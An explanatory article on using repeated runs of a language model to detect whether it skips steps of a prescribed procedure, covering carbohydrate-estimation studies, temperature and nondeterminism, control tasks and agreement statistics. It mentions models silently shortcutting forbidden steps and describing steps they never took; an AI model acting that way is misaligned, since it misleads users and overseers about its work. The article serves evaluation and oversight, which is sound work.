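# Run-to-run output variance as a cheap signal that a model is not following a procedure

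## What repeated runs can reveal about a procedure

Run-to-run variance is how much a language model's results or actions differ when it repeats a task with the same input and settings. Developers can use it as a rough test of whether a model is following the procedure in its instructions. Arithmetic done properly gives the same result every time, but guesses tend to vary, so a model whose answer changes with each run may not be doing the work. The test is inexpensive, but it is less clear how much it proves, because few published studies compare variance with skipped steps, and most compare it with wrong answers instead.

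In diabetes care, for example, people who inject insulin count the carbohydrate in a meal to work out the dose, and some apps now use an AI model to count it from a photograph. For Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, published in April 2026, the independent researcher Tim Street sent each of 13 photographs of real meals to four models about 500 times per model, always with the same prompt, for a total of 26,904 queries. According to YeGoblynQueenne, a Hacker News commenter who quoted the preprint's methods, the temperature (a setting that controls randomness) was 0.01, close to the minimum.

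Each of the four models gave varying estimates for the same photograph. The table shows the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the "insulin swing". The swing is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, converted to insulin at one unit per 10 g of carbohydrate.

| Model | Median variation | Median insulin swing | Worst insulin swing |
|---|---|---|---|
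| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 units | 13.6 units |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 units | 16.6 units |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 10.3% | 2.9 units | 16.2 units |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 units | 42.9 units |

The 42.9-unit difference came from a photograph of paella, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ranged from 55 g to 484 g, a difference that could kill someone. But a single stray answer can set the range, and further runs can only widen it, so the coefficient of variation is a better guide to what a typical user would see. On the five photographs with the best reference values, 37% of GPT-5.4's estimates would have put the dose wrong by more than two units, compared with none of Claude's. Diabettech's *Almost AGI?* later examined newer models and reported that they still had not been shown to outperform people at the task.

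None of this shows how the models reached their numbers. According to jeroenhd, a Hacker News commenter, the prompt instructed the model to take some figures from a nutrition authority and not from the look of the food. A model that followed this instruction would still have had to judge the portion size by eye, and one that ignored it could have given an imprecisely recalled figure for paella. The estimates would vary between runs in both cases. Ukv, another commenter in the thread, pointed out that the required format put the estimate before the notes, so the notes could not have influenced the estimate. Street's study measures agreement and, for nine of the photographs, correctness, but it does not establish whether any model skipped a step, because he recorded only answers and food labels.

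### Procedures, runs and randomness

A *procedure* here means a method with checkable steps that the user gives the model in advance, such as a grading rubric, an algorithm or an operating instruction. A *run* is one complete attempt at the task, started afresh with the same input and settings. A *guess* is an answer, right or wrong, that the model produces without carrying out the steps. A *slip* is an error in one step by a model that otherwise follows the procedure.

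*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), a study of how well models execute written procedures, includes a sample prompt with two inputs, x = 5 and y = 8, and five steps: add x and y (13), multiply by y (104), divide by y (13), subtract y (5), and multiply by y again (40). A model that follows every step but calculates 13 − 8 as 6 has made a slip, and it returns 48. A model that writes either 48 or 40 without doing any of the arithmetic has guessed, even though 40 is correct.

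The words "same input" in the definition of a run matter more than they seem to. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, collected 20 pairs of meal photographs, each pair showing one meal from two angles or with the dishes rearranged, and sent every photograph 60 times to GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. If Y is an estimate and μ the average estimate for a photograph, the expected squared difference between an estimate for photograph A and an estimate for photograph B splits into separate parts:

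E[(Y_A − Y_B)²] = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B)

The squared difference of the averages reflects sensitivity to the picture, and only the two variances measure run-to-run variance. GPT-5.1 varied more than GPT-4o overall, mainly because its outputs changed more when the picture changed. Its run-to-run variance was about the same as GPT-4o's. A single run per photograph could not have separated these two sources of variation.

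Repeated runs differ mostly because language models generate text by *sampling*. A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text and affects every later draw, so a different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

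*Temperature* is a number that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the draw. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model would write "28" 60% of the time and "30" 40% of the time, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the ratio, which gives about 69% and 31%. At 0.01 the ratio is 1.5 to the hundredth power, so "30" should effectively never appear.

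In theory, then, nearly all of Street's runs should have matched, but they did not. Wang and colleagues also note that models keep some randomness even under settings that should remove it. A low temperature does not guarantee identical runs, and variance that remains when the settings are the same does not have to come from guessing.

### When disagreement counts as evidence

If a procedure has one correct output, every run that follows it correctly produces that output. A model that guesses instead draws from a distribution of plausible answers, and how often two guesses match depends on that distribution. Two guesses match one time in ten if ten answers are equally likely, but about nine times in ten if one answer has 95% of the probability, which makes the guessing hard to detect by comparing runs.

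Runs can therefore agree or differ whether or not the model followed the procedure:

| | Procedure followed | Procedure not followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs agree** | Every run works through the five arithmetic steps and returns 40. | Every run multiplies 5 by 8, ignores the steps and returns 40. |
| **Runs differ** | Every run applies a rubric that asks for a mark out of five for tone, and the marks split between 3 and 4. | Runs skip the arithmetic and return 40, 48 and 65. |

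The shortcut in the top right cell really exists, because the five steps reduce to x times y. The sample prompt forbids the model to "reinterpret or optimize steps", so a model that notices the shortcut and just multiplies breaks the procedure but gets the right answer every time. The answers alone would not reveal the violation, however many times the prompt was run.

In Diabettech's *Five AI models, three users, one finding*, Street gave five models a week of glucose readings from each of three insulin users and asked for pump settings, including the insulin sensitivity factor, which is how far one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose. The users' own values ranged from 45 to 163, but Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended 49 to 51 for all three. When Street asked two of the models for typical settings without supplying readings, they gave roughly 50 to 60. Gemini's steady answers therefore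 seem to have come from a textbook average and hardly at all from the data. Comparing answers across different people exposed this, whereas repeated runs on one person's data would have looked reassuring. The result is only suggestive about adherence, because there were just three users and Street had not predicted the pattern.

So disagreement is evidence of a skipped procedure only so far as it is likelier when the model skips the procedure than when it follows it. Bayes' rule puts this exactly:

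odds of skipping, given disagreement = prior odds of skipping × P(disagreement | skipped) / P(disagreement | followed)

In an invented example, a model skips the procedure on one input in five, which is odds of 1 to 4. On an arithmetic task, its runs disagree on 60% of inputs when it skips the procedure and 5% when it follows it. The fraction is 12, so seeing disagreement raises the odds of skipping to 3 to 1 and the probability from 20% to 75%. With a loose rubric, runs might disagree on 60% of inputs when the model skips it and 50% even when the model applies it faithfully. The fraction is then 1.2 and the probability rises only to 23%, so disagreement is almost no evidence of skipping.

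The same rule applies when runs agree. On the arithmetic task, agreement would lower the probability of skipping from 20% to about 10%, which is some evidence that the model followed the procedure but far from proof.

The denominator depends on the *noise floor*, the variance that remains when the procedure is known to have been followed. Vague instructions and occasional errors both raise it. If a model has an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it completes five steps without error 95% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. The outputs of a long procedure can therefore vary widely even when the model faithfully attempts every step.

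How much a model's guesses vary between runs depends on how many answers are possible. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems from Stanford AIMS Lab, notes that sampling usually causes little variation on items that are simply right or wrong, because most models answer them the same way each time. Open-ended tasks such as essays and code can earn different scores from run to run. Guessing is much easier to detect from variance when a question asks for an estimate in grams than when it asks for a yes or no.

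### Precision, trueness and adherence

Measurement science has long studied repeated results and has terms for part of the problem. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), an international standard, defines *precision* as how closely results obtained under stipulated conditions agree with each other. *Trueness* is how close the average of a large number of results is to the true or accepted value. Accuracy covers both. JCGM's *measurement precision*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, warns against using "precision" to mean accuracy.

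Street's photograph of a cheese sandwich shows that precision does not guarantee trueness. The packet listed 20 g of carbohydrate per slice of bread, so the sandwich held 40 g. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered about 28 g in 510 queries with a coefficient of variation of 0.3%, which is high precision but poor trueness. Both Gemini models also settled near 28 g. GPT-5.4 averaged 74 g and varied widely, so its answers had neither precision nor trueness. Averaging more of Claude's answers would still have given a result about 12 g too low, because trueness concerns systematic error rather than random error, as JCGM's *measurement trueness* notes.

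But precision and trueness don't measure whether the method was followed, which matters most here. ISO defines a test result as a value obtained by "carrying out a specified test method", so the standard covers how closely results agree given that the laboratory used the method. With a language model, the use of the method is in doubt, and the repeated-runs test tries to infer it from how closely the results agree. That inference is much less secure than the one the standard supports.

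Studies often merge agreement, correctness and adherence, which are better kept separate. Agreement is a property of a set of runs. Correctness is a property of a single answer, and checking it requires a reference value. Adherence is a property of a single run, and checking it requires comparing a record of what the model did with the steps it should have taken.

A model can give the right answer without following the procedure. If a shop's policy requires an eligibility check before any refund, an assistant that approves a refund without the check will still be correct when the customer happens to be eligible. A model can also follow a procedure perfectly and be wrong. If the procedure requires the model to look up bread in a table that is out of date, every run will give the same wrong answer.

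*ContractEval* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how hard it is to detect skipped steps and other procedural faults from a final answer. The study planted one known fault at a time in 200 clean executions of ten written procedures. The faults included omitted steps, wrong branches and steps in the wrong order, and they often left the final answer plausible. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B) then acted as judges. They averaged 0.495 on detection when they saw only the output, and 0.570 when they also saw the record of the model's actions. The best judge still missed 29% of the faulty cases. Few results concern adherence directly, as this one does, but the faults were planted by hand and the study did not test whether repeated runs would have caught them.

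Wang and colleagues found that their models' estimates varied most for nutrients such as salt and fibre, which are hard to see in a photograph. They interpreted this variation as a sign that the model "has to rely more on prior knowledge to probabilistically guess". This interpretation is plausible, but they did not compare the estimates with true values, and they describe the estimation process as a black box. Their prompt also did not specify a method for reading the image, so the models had no procedure to skip. The finding supports a link between variance and limited visual evidence, but linking variance to disobeyed instructions would require a separate test.

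### Why the signal is cheap

Checking adherence directly takes a lot of work. Singh and colleagues had people audit a map of the required steps for every procedure, then worked out which steps applied to each query. Repeated runs require neither this work nor an answer key. Street had no reference value for the restaurant paella, but he could still show that one model's estimates for it spanned 429 g. The method also requires no access to the model's internals and no trained detector, so anyone who can send a prompt twice can try it. Researchers already use repeated runs to deal with wrong answers, through self-consistency (sampling several answers and taking the most common) and semantic entropy (a measure of how much the sampled answers vary in meaning).

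Asking the model how sure it is would take one run instead of several, but the answers were close to useless as a guide to correctness when Street's prompt included this question for every food item. The correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was between −0.01 and −0.17 for the four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average error was 17.3 g when it reported confidence above 0.85, compared with 9.1 g when it reported less.

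The repeated-runs test costs whatever the extra runs cost. Street's pump-settings study, which included a week of glucose readings in each prompt, cost about $260 for 1,950 calls, or about 13 cents a call. Diabettech advises app users to ask three to five times and look at the spread, which would cost about 40 to 67 cents per question at that rate.

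## Setting up the repeats: what to hold fixed and how many to run

Before the first run, the tester has to work out how much the results should differ when the model follows its instructions. Diabettech, which advises asking three to five times, assumes that matching answers are reassuring. This holds for a carbohydrate count, which has one right value, but not for every procedure.

### What the procedure fixes

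Some procedures, such as a dosing formula or the five arithmetic steps described earlier, allow exactly one output. If two runs give different outputs, at least one is wrong, and the tester only has to find out why.

Other procedures allow several outputs. If a shop's policy says "offer a refund or a replacement", runs that split between the two tell the tester nothing, because both follow the policy. An offer of a voucher breaks it, even if every run makes the same offer. The tester should therefore write down which differences count before looking at any results. For a grading task, that might mean comparing the marks and ignoring the comments. For code, it might mean comparing what the programs return on the same inputs, since two correct programs can look quite different. (Ambiguous instructions can also create several acceptable outputs that nobody intended.)

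A few procedures require a random output, and for these, agreement between runs is the warning sign. A model told to roll a die should give different numbers in different runs. If m outcomes are equally likely, the chance that k runs all match is (1/m)^(k−1), which is 1 in 36 for three rolls of a die and about 1 in 10 million for ten.

### When a random procedure gives the same answer every time

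Language models often fail this reversed test badly. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 families of open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) for a random integer between 1 and N. He calculated each integer's probability directly from the model's token probabilities instead of counting sampled answers. The calculation included the probability that the model stops after writing the number, because otherwise the "1" at the start of "17" would count as an answer of 1.

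Ansari measured how uneven each distribution was by the share of probability that would have to move to make it even. For the range 1 to 30, this is 0 if every integer is equally likely and 0.967 if one integer has all the probability. The base version of gemma-3-4b, trained only to continue text, scored 0.135. After instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to respond to requests, it scored 0.966 and gave 17 with a probability of 0.9996. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models that Ansari could compare, the tuned model scored higher, though the most likely integer varied between tuned models. As a control, he analysed two real random-number generators in the same way, and they scored 0.004 and 0.009.

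Larger commercial models also repeat one answer when told to pick at random. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by telling them to pick a random integer from −10 to 10, with 50 trials each at temperature 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same integer in every trial, whether the prompt was in English or Chinese. Kimi K2.5 did so only in Chinese. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) had already found that models often give fixed answers to such requests and that the answer depends on the prompt's language.

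These results concern adherence rather than correctness, since no single number is wrong. But they come from outputs alone, and it's unclear whether the models could have complied. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions and concluded that applications needing statistical guarantees should use external tools. A sensible procedure would tell the model to call a random-number function, so that you could check the log to see whether it did.

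Even then, a repeated number doesn't always mean the model failed to follow the procedure. Many random-number functions accept a *seed*, a starting value that makes them produce the same sequence each time, and a tester may have left one in place. A temperature of 0 can also cause repeats. At that setting a model always picks its most likely answer, so even a very slight preference for 17 would make it give 17 every time. The reversed test therefore needs an unseeded function, or a temperature of 1 if the model has to pick the number itself.

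Variation is weaker evidence here than repetition. Most of Zheng and colleagues' models gave different integers, but they favoured 3 and 7, positive or negative, so the choices were not uniformly random.

In any repeated-runs test, asking for ten answers in one message is no substitute for ten separate runs. When Zhao and colleagues asked for many numbers in one request, the median model passed the test for 7% of the distributions, but when they sent a separate request for each number, 10 of the 11 models passed for none. Within a single request, a model can use the numbers it has already written to spread out the next ones.

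### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Outputs often vary between runs even at temperature 0, the obvious setting for removing randomness when a procedure should give one output. *Temperature*, a page of the AI company Cohere's documentation, still claims that this setting "will always yield the same output".

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, were among the first to measure how much outputs vary under settings meant to make them repeatable. They gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed. Accuracy on the same questions differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs. On college mathematics, with a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and its full text was never identical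 across all ten. On a simple navigation task, its choices matched for 99.6% of the questions. The models had no procedure to follow, so these figures measure how stable the answers were, not whether the models skipped steps.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the main cause in September 2025, in an analysis that the software developer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog. It works like this:

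1. At temperature 0 the model makes no random draw. It takes the token with the highest score, so identical scores would always produce identical text.
2. The scores come from long sums of decimal numbers, and the computer rounds as it adds. Because of the rounding, the order of the additions matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, includes an extreme case: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.
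3. A server processes requests from many users together, in a *batch*, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software arranges the sums differently for different batch sizes, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at different moments.
4. Usually the change is too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost tied for first place, it can decide which one wins.
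5. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can go another way.

According to the Thinking Machines analysis, the calculation rarely contains a step that depends on the order in which parallel processors finish, and servers without graphics processors also have run-to-run variance. Engineers had often blamed the unpredictable finishing order for this variance.

Ansari ran the same models at temperature 0, always taking the top-scoring token, on two machines that rounded numbers differently. The machines agreed in 117 of 125 conditions. In the other eight, the rounding reversed a near-tie between tokens and changed the model's favourite number. Temperature 0 removes the ordinary randomness of sampling, but a tiny numerical difference can then completely change which token is chosen. At temperature 1 the same difference would hardly matter, because two almost equal tokens would each come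 up about half the time on either machine.

This could explain some of the variation Street saw in carbohydrate estimates at a temperature of 0.01, although he couldn't check without access to the servers.

Software can prevent this by adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and Thinking Machines released code that does so. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a post by Morph, a company that sells code-editing models, reports that 1,000 identical requests gave 80 different outputs with ordinary software and one with the new code. Morph says the new code takes about 34% more computing time. Atil and colleagues got identical outputs more simply, by running Llama-3-8B on their own processors without the usual speed optimisations.

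### What providers still let a tester set

Developers can no longer set the temperature on many current commercial models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they must remove the temperature setting from a request unless they have switched reasoning off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. GPT-6.1 Terra does allow it, but a tester who switches reasoning off to get a steadier answer may also disable the model's ability to work through the procedure.

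Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* likewise tells developers to omit temperature, as well as top-p and top-k, which restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. Some values of these settings cause an error. Reasoning is always on in these models, and the model determines how much it does, so two runs can also differ in the amount of reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping or worse results on complex reasoning. Street ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.01, so his figures for that model may partly reflect a setting Google advises against. The developer Schmalbach (2026) reports, in a blog post about Google's migration guide, that two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, accept the temperature setting but ignore it. This is worse for a tester than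 an error message, because a test set to temperature 0 would run with ordinary randomness without the tester knowing.

With these models, the tester can't remove the sampling noise, so they have to measure it. Identical runs are still possible with an open-weight model if the tester controls the software that runs it.

### Versions, searches and tools that remember

Some variation comes from changes that the tester could have prevented. Providers replace models, so a general name such as "latest" can switch to a new version halfway through a test. Deliberately changing models can also change other settings. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium reasoning effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, and Anthropic warns that a developer who doesn't set the level will see the change only in the cost, speed and results. Anthropic also offers an option that sends declined requests to a different model, so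 one of the ten runs could come from Claude Opus 5 instead. The tester should fix the exact version and effort level, turn off such fallbacks, and record which model answered each time.

Live search can also make faithful runs differ. If a procedure requires the model to look up the current exchange rate, a run at noon and one at one o'clock can give different totals. The tester can save the search results from the first run and reuse them in every later run.

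Tools that keep data from earlier runs are harder to spot. Suppose an assistant approves a refund in the first run and writes it to the shop's database. In the second run the order already shows a refund, so the assistant correctly refuses. The runs differ because their inputs differed. The tester has to restore the database, files and any stored memory before each run. Stored data can also produce false agreement. If a tool saves its first answer and returns it in every later run, ten runs will match because only the first produced a new answer.

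It also helps to interleave the runs of different tasks. If one task runs only in the morning and another only in the evening, the effect of a busier server could look like a difference between the tasks.

### How much agents vary when nothing has changed

*Agents*, which work through a task by calling tools and reading the results, have many more chances to diverge than a model that answers one question. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this with SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check whether the agent's repair works. The study combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. Each of the six combinations attempted every problem ten times at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000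 runs.

The share of problems solved varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs. The widest gap came at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 on the simpler scaffold solved between 60.6% and 66.6%. Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread for any of the six agents, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average on the simpler scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who lowers the temperature to reduce the variation may therefore end up testing a less capable agent.

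Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token at which two runs differed. For DeepSWE-preview on the same scaffold, the median was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, which is very early in a long trajectory. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django, then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file whose location it had assumed, put its fix in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

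The overall scores don't show most of this variation, because successes on some problems cancel out failures on others. On the other scaffold, at temperature 1, DeepSWE-preview's ten scores all fell between 31.6% and 37.0%. But in five attempts it would solve 52.9% of the problems at least once and only 15.5% every time, so its results would be mixed on 37.4% of them. A tester who wants to find guesses has to compare runs input by input, because two runs can have the same total and disagree on a third of the cases.

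The study measured whether repairs worked, and the agents had no written procedure to follow. It shows that agents' actions and results vary a good deal for ordinary reasons, so it doesn't justify treating every divergence as a skipped step.

### Measuring the noise floor with a control task

A tester can estimate the noise floor, the variance that remains when the model follows the procedure, by running a *control task*. This is a task similar to the real one, but in which the tester can verify each step. It should use the same model, settings, tools and output format as the real test. It should also be as long, because mistakes accumulate over a long procedure and a shorter control would give too low an estimate.

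For the five arithmetic steps, the tester could write a tool that reveals each step only after the model submits a result for the previous one. The tool's log then records whether the model did every step in order. This is better than asking the model to describe its work afterwards, because a model can describe steps it never took. Showing one step at a time does make the task easier than showing them all at once, so the true noise floor may be somewhat higher than the measured one.

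The tester then discards any run that skipped a step and checks how often the remaining runs disagree. Runs with slips have to stay in, because runs in which every step was correct would all return 40, and keeping only those would make the noise floor zero by construction.

If the remaining runs disagree on 2 of 40 control inputs, the estimated noise floor is 5%. This estimate is the denominator of the Bayes fraction in the previous section, so small errors in it matter. In that section's invented example, disagreement raised the probability of skipping to 75% with a noise floor of 5%, but would raise it to only 50% with a noise floor of 15%. Forty inputs give only a rough estimate. Even if the runs agreed on all 40, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

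A second control can estimate the numerator, which is how often runs disagree when the model guesses. The tester sends the same inputs but tells the model to answer at once without doing the steps. This is harder with models such as Claude Fable 5.2, whose reasoning developers can't switch off. A model may also guess differently when told to than when it skips steps unprompted. Still, if forced guesses match in nearly every run, the tester will learn very little from repeating the real task about whether the model followed the procedure.

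If possible, the control is also worth running on two systems. Atil and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's answers varied between runs on a hosted service but were identical on their own machines, so the model alone could not have caused the variation.

### How many runs to make

The number of runs depends on which failures the tester wants to catch. If a model is guessing and its most likely answer has probability p, the chance that all k runs give that answer is p^k, and in that case the guessing looks like a carefully followed procedure.

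| Probability of the favourite | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A model that guesses, but gives its favourite answer with probability 0.7, would go undetected about a third of the time with three runs and 3% of the time with ten. To bring that chance below 5%, the tester needs at least ln(0.05)/ln(p) runs, where p is the probability of the favourite answer. That is 9 runs for a p of 0.7, 29 for 0.9 and 59 for 0.95. For gemma-3-4b and its favourite number, 17, it would take about 7,500. Because each run costs money, adding more soon stops being a sensible way to catch a model with a very strong favourite.

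A different question is how common a particular answer really is. Say the correct output is 40 and 8 of 10 runs return it. The observed share is 0.8, but the model's true rate of returning 40 could be higher or lower. *Hoeffding's inequality*, a general result about averages, puts a limit on the error. If the runs are independent, then with probability at least 1 − d the observed share lies within

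√(ln(2/d) / (2k))

of the true rate. For 95% confidence, d is 0.05, and the margin is 0.78 for 3 runs, 0.43 for 10 and 0.30 for 20. So 8 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate as low as 0.37. The margin shrinks slowly, because halving it takes four times as many runs. It is also cautious, since it has to cover every possible case. When all ten runs return 40, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true rate at 0.57 or more, whereas an exact binomial calculation puts it at 0.69 or more.

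The margin applies only to an answer that the tester chose before seeing the runs. Often there is no answer key, so the tester reports the share of runs that gave the most common answer, known as the agreement share. This share is biased upward because the tester picks the answer after seeing which one occurred most often. Three runs that give three different answers still produce an agreement share of one third, even if the model was choosing among thousands of possible answers.

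The bias can be large. Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of ten answers, so each has a true probability of 0.1. In three runs, the answers are all different 72% of the time, exactly two match 27% of the time, and all three match 1% of the time. The average agreement share is therefore 0.43, more than four times the true probability. One remedy is to find the most common answer in a first set of runs and measure how often it appears in a fresh set, so that the answer is chosen before its frequency is measured.

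### More runs or more inputs

The arithmetic so far covers one input, but most testers want to know how a model behaves across many. Their results are then uncertain both because repeated runs on the same input differ and because some inputs are harder than others, and more runs per input reduce only the first kind of uncertainty.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts for correctness. They gave 99 programming problems to 16 models, with five runs for each problem under each of two prompts, and an online judge marked every program as passed or failed. If a benchmark has N problems with R runs each, the variance of its average score is

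(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

Here σ_b² is the variance of the success rate across problems, and μ_w is the average variance within a problem. The variance within a problem is p(1 − p) if the model solves it with probability p. The number of runs divides only μ_w, so adding runs does not reduce the σ_b² term.

If σ_b² = 0.15, μ_w = 0.05 and the tester can make 500 runs, five runs on each of 100 problems give a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, while one run on each of 500 problems gives 2.0 points. Unlimited runs on the 100 problems would only reduce the 4.0-point error to 3.9.

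Real models behaved much like this example. For the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study, unlimited repeats could have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14%. On about 80% of the problems, models either passed all five runs or failed all five, which left little variation to average away. Treating five runs on 99 problems as 495 independent results made the interval about half as wide as it should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

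Someone testing for skipped procedures can't simply follow the benchmark designer's rule, because variation within an input, which is a nuisance in a benchmark, is the signal here. Detecting it takes at least two runs per input. Beyond that, spreading the runs over more inputs is usually better. Suppose a guessing model gives its favourite answer with probability 0.95 on half of all inputs and 0.5 on the other half. Thirty runs on one randomly chosen input would all give the favourite 11% of the time. With three runs on each of ten inputs, every run would give its input's favourite only 0.08% of the time, because it's very unlikely that all ten inputs would have a strong favourite.

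That reasoning applies when the question is whether the model guesses at all. If a decision rests on a single input, such as one patient's dose, runs on other inputs can't replace repeated runs on that one.

Comparing two versions of a prompt requires a separate calculation of how many runs to do. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that for agents like theirs, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of the whole benchmark, each version needs about 9 full runs to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point one. They aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement and a 5% false-alarm rate. Their standard deviation is for the share of problems solved, so detecting a change in how often a model skips steps would require a new estimate.

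Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot of two or three runs per problem to estimate both parts of the variance before running more. The pilot should use the same settings as the real test. They used a temperature of 0.3, and the within-problem part could well be larger at 1.0, the temperature Google recommends for Gemini 3. If a tester then does extra runs on the inputs whose pilot runs disagreed, agreement on those inputs should be calculated from the new runs alone, because the inputs were chosen for their disagreement in the pilot.

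## Measuring agreement between final answers

After the runs finish, the tester needs to measure how much their final answers disagree. Simple statistics are enough for labels, short answers and numbers. Free text is harder to compare because two answers can mean the same thing in almost entirely different words.

### Labels and short answers

Suppose ten runs of the five arithmetic steps return 40 seven times, 48 twice and 65 once. The agreement share is 0.7. This ignores how the other three runs differ from each other, whereas *entropy* takes every answer into account. If p_i is the share of runs that gave answer i, the entropy is

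H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

which here is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Entropy is 0 when all the runs agree and highest when they all differ.

| How ten runs split | Agreement share | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |
| All different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

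A 7–3 split between two answers may mean that the instruction has two possible readings. A 7–1–1–1 split among four answers looks more like guesses or slips. Neither pattern proves its cause. Both have an agreement share of 70%, but the second has higher entropy. Before counting, the tester has to put the answers in the same format, or "40" and "40.0" will count as a disagreement.

Entropy measured from a small number of runs is too low, because some of the answers the model could give never appear. If a model is equally likely to give any of ten answers, its true entropy is 2.30 nats. Five runs can show at most five different answers, so the measured entropy can't exceed 1.61 nats, and its average over many such tests would be about 1.35. The agreement share is biased upward for small samples, as the previous section explained, so both measures make a model look more consistent than it is.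 Because the entropy bias depends on the number of runs, an entropy from five runs can't be compared with one from ten.

### Correcting for chance

Runs sometimes agree only because one label is very common. Suppose a model checks 100 expense claims twice, labels each one "approve" or "query", and gives 90 of them the same label both times. If 95% of all the labels are "approve", only ten of the 200 are "query". Each of the ten claims the runs disagree on has one of those "query" labels, so the runs never agree to query the same claim.

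*Krippendorff's alpha*, a statistic from content analysis, corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between runs on the same input. D_e is the disagreement that would remain after shuffling all the answers at random across the inputs. Perfect agreement gives an α of 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. For the expense claims, D_o is 0.10 and D_e is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, so α is −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If the model had used each label half the time, D_e would be 0.5 and the same 90% agreement would give an α of 0.80. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) uses a similar 95% example to argue that studies of AI graders should report α instead of plain agreement.

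For marks on a scale, the formula can count 1 versus 5 as a bigger disagreement than 3 versus 4.

α compares the spread of answers within each input to the spread across all inputs, so it needs many inputs and can't be calculated for one patient's dose. It is also undefined if every run gives the same label to every input, because D_e is then zero. If both runs approved all 100 expense claims, the results wouldn't show whether the model had applied the expenses policy or hadn't read the claims, so the undefined value is less of a flaw than it seems.

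### Numbers

Suppose five runs estimate the carbohydrate in a meal at 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 g. The mean is 60 g. To get the standard deviation, the tester squares each estimate's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by the number of runs minus one and takes the square root, which gives √(250/4) = 7.9 g. Dividing this by the mean gives a coefficient of variation of 13%.

If the last estimate had been 120 g, the mean would be 70 g and the coefficient of variation 41%, but the median would still be 60 g. With only five runs, the individual values are worth checking as well as the summary statistics.

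The standard deviation can also hide a split between two answers. If five runs give 40 g and five give 80 g, the mean is 60 g, which no run gave, and the coefficient of variation is 35%. A tester who saw only the coefficient might think the answers were widely scattered, when the model may have been switching between one portion and two.

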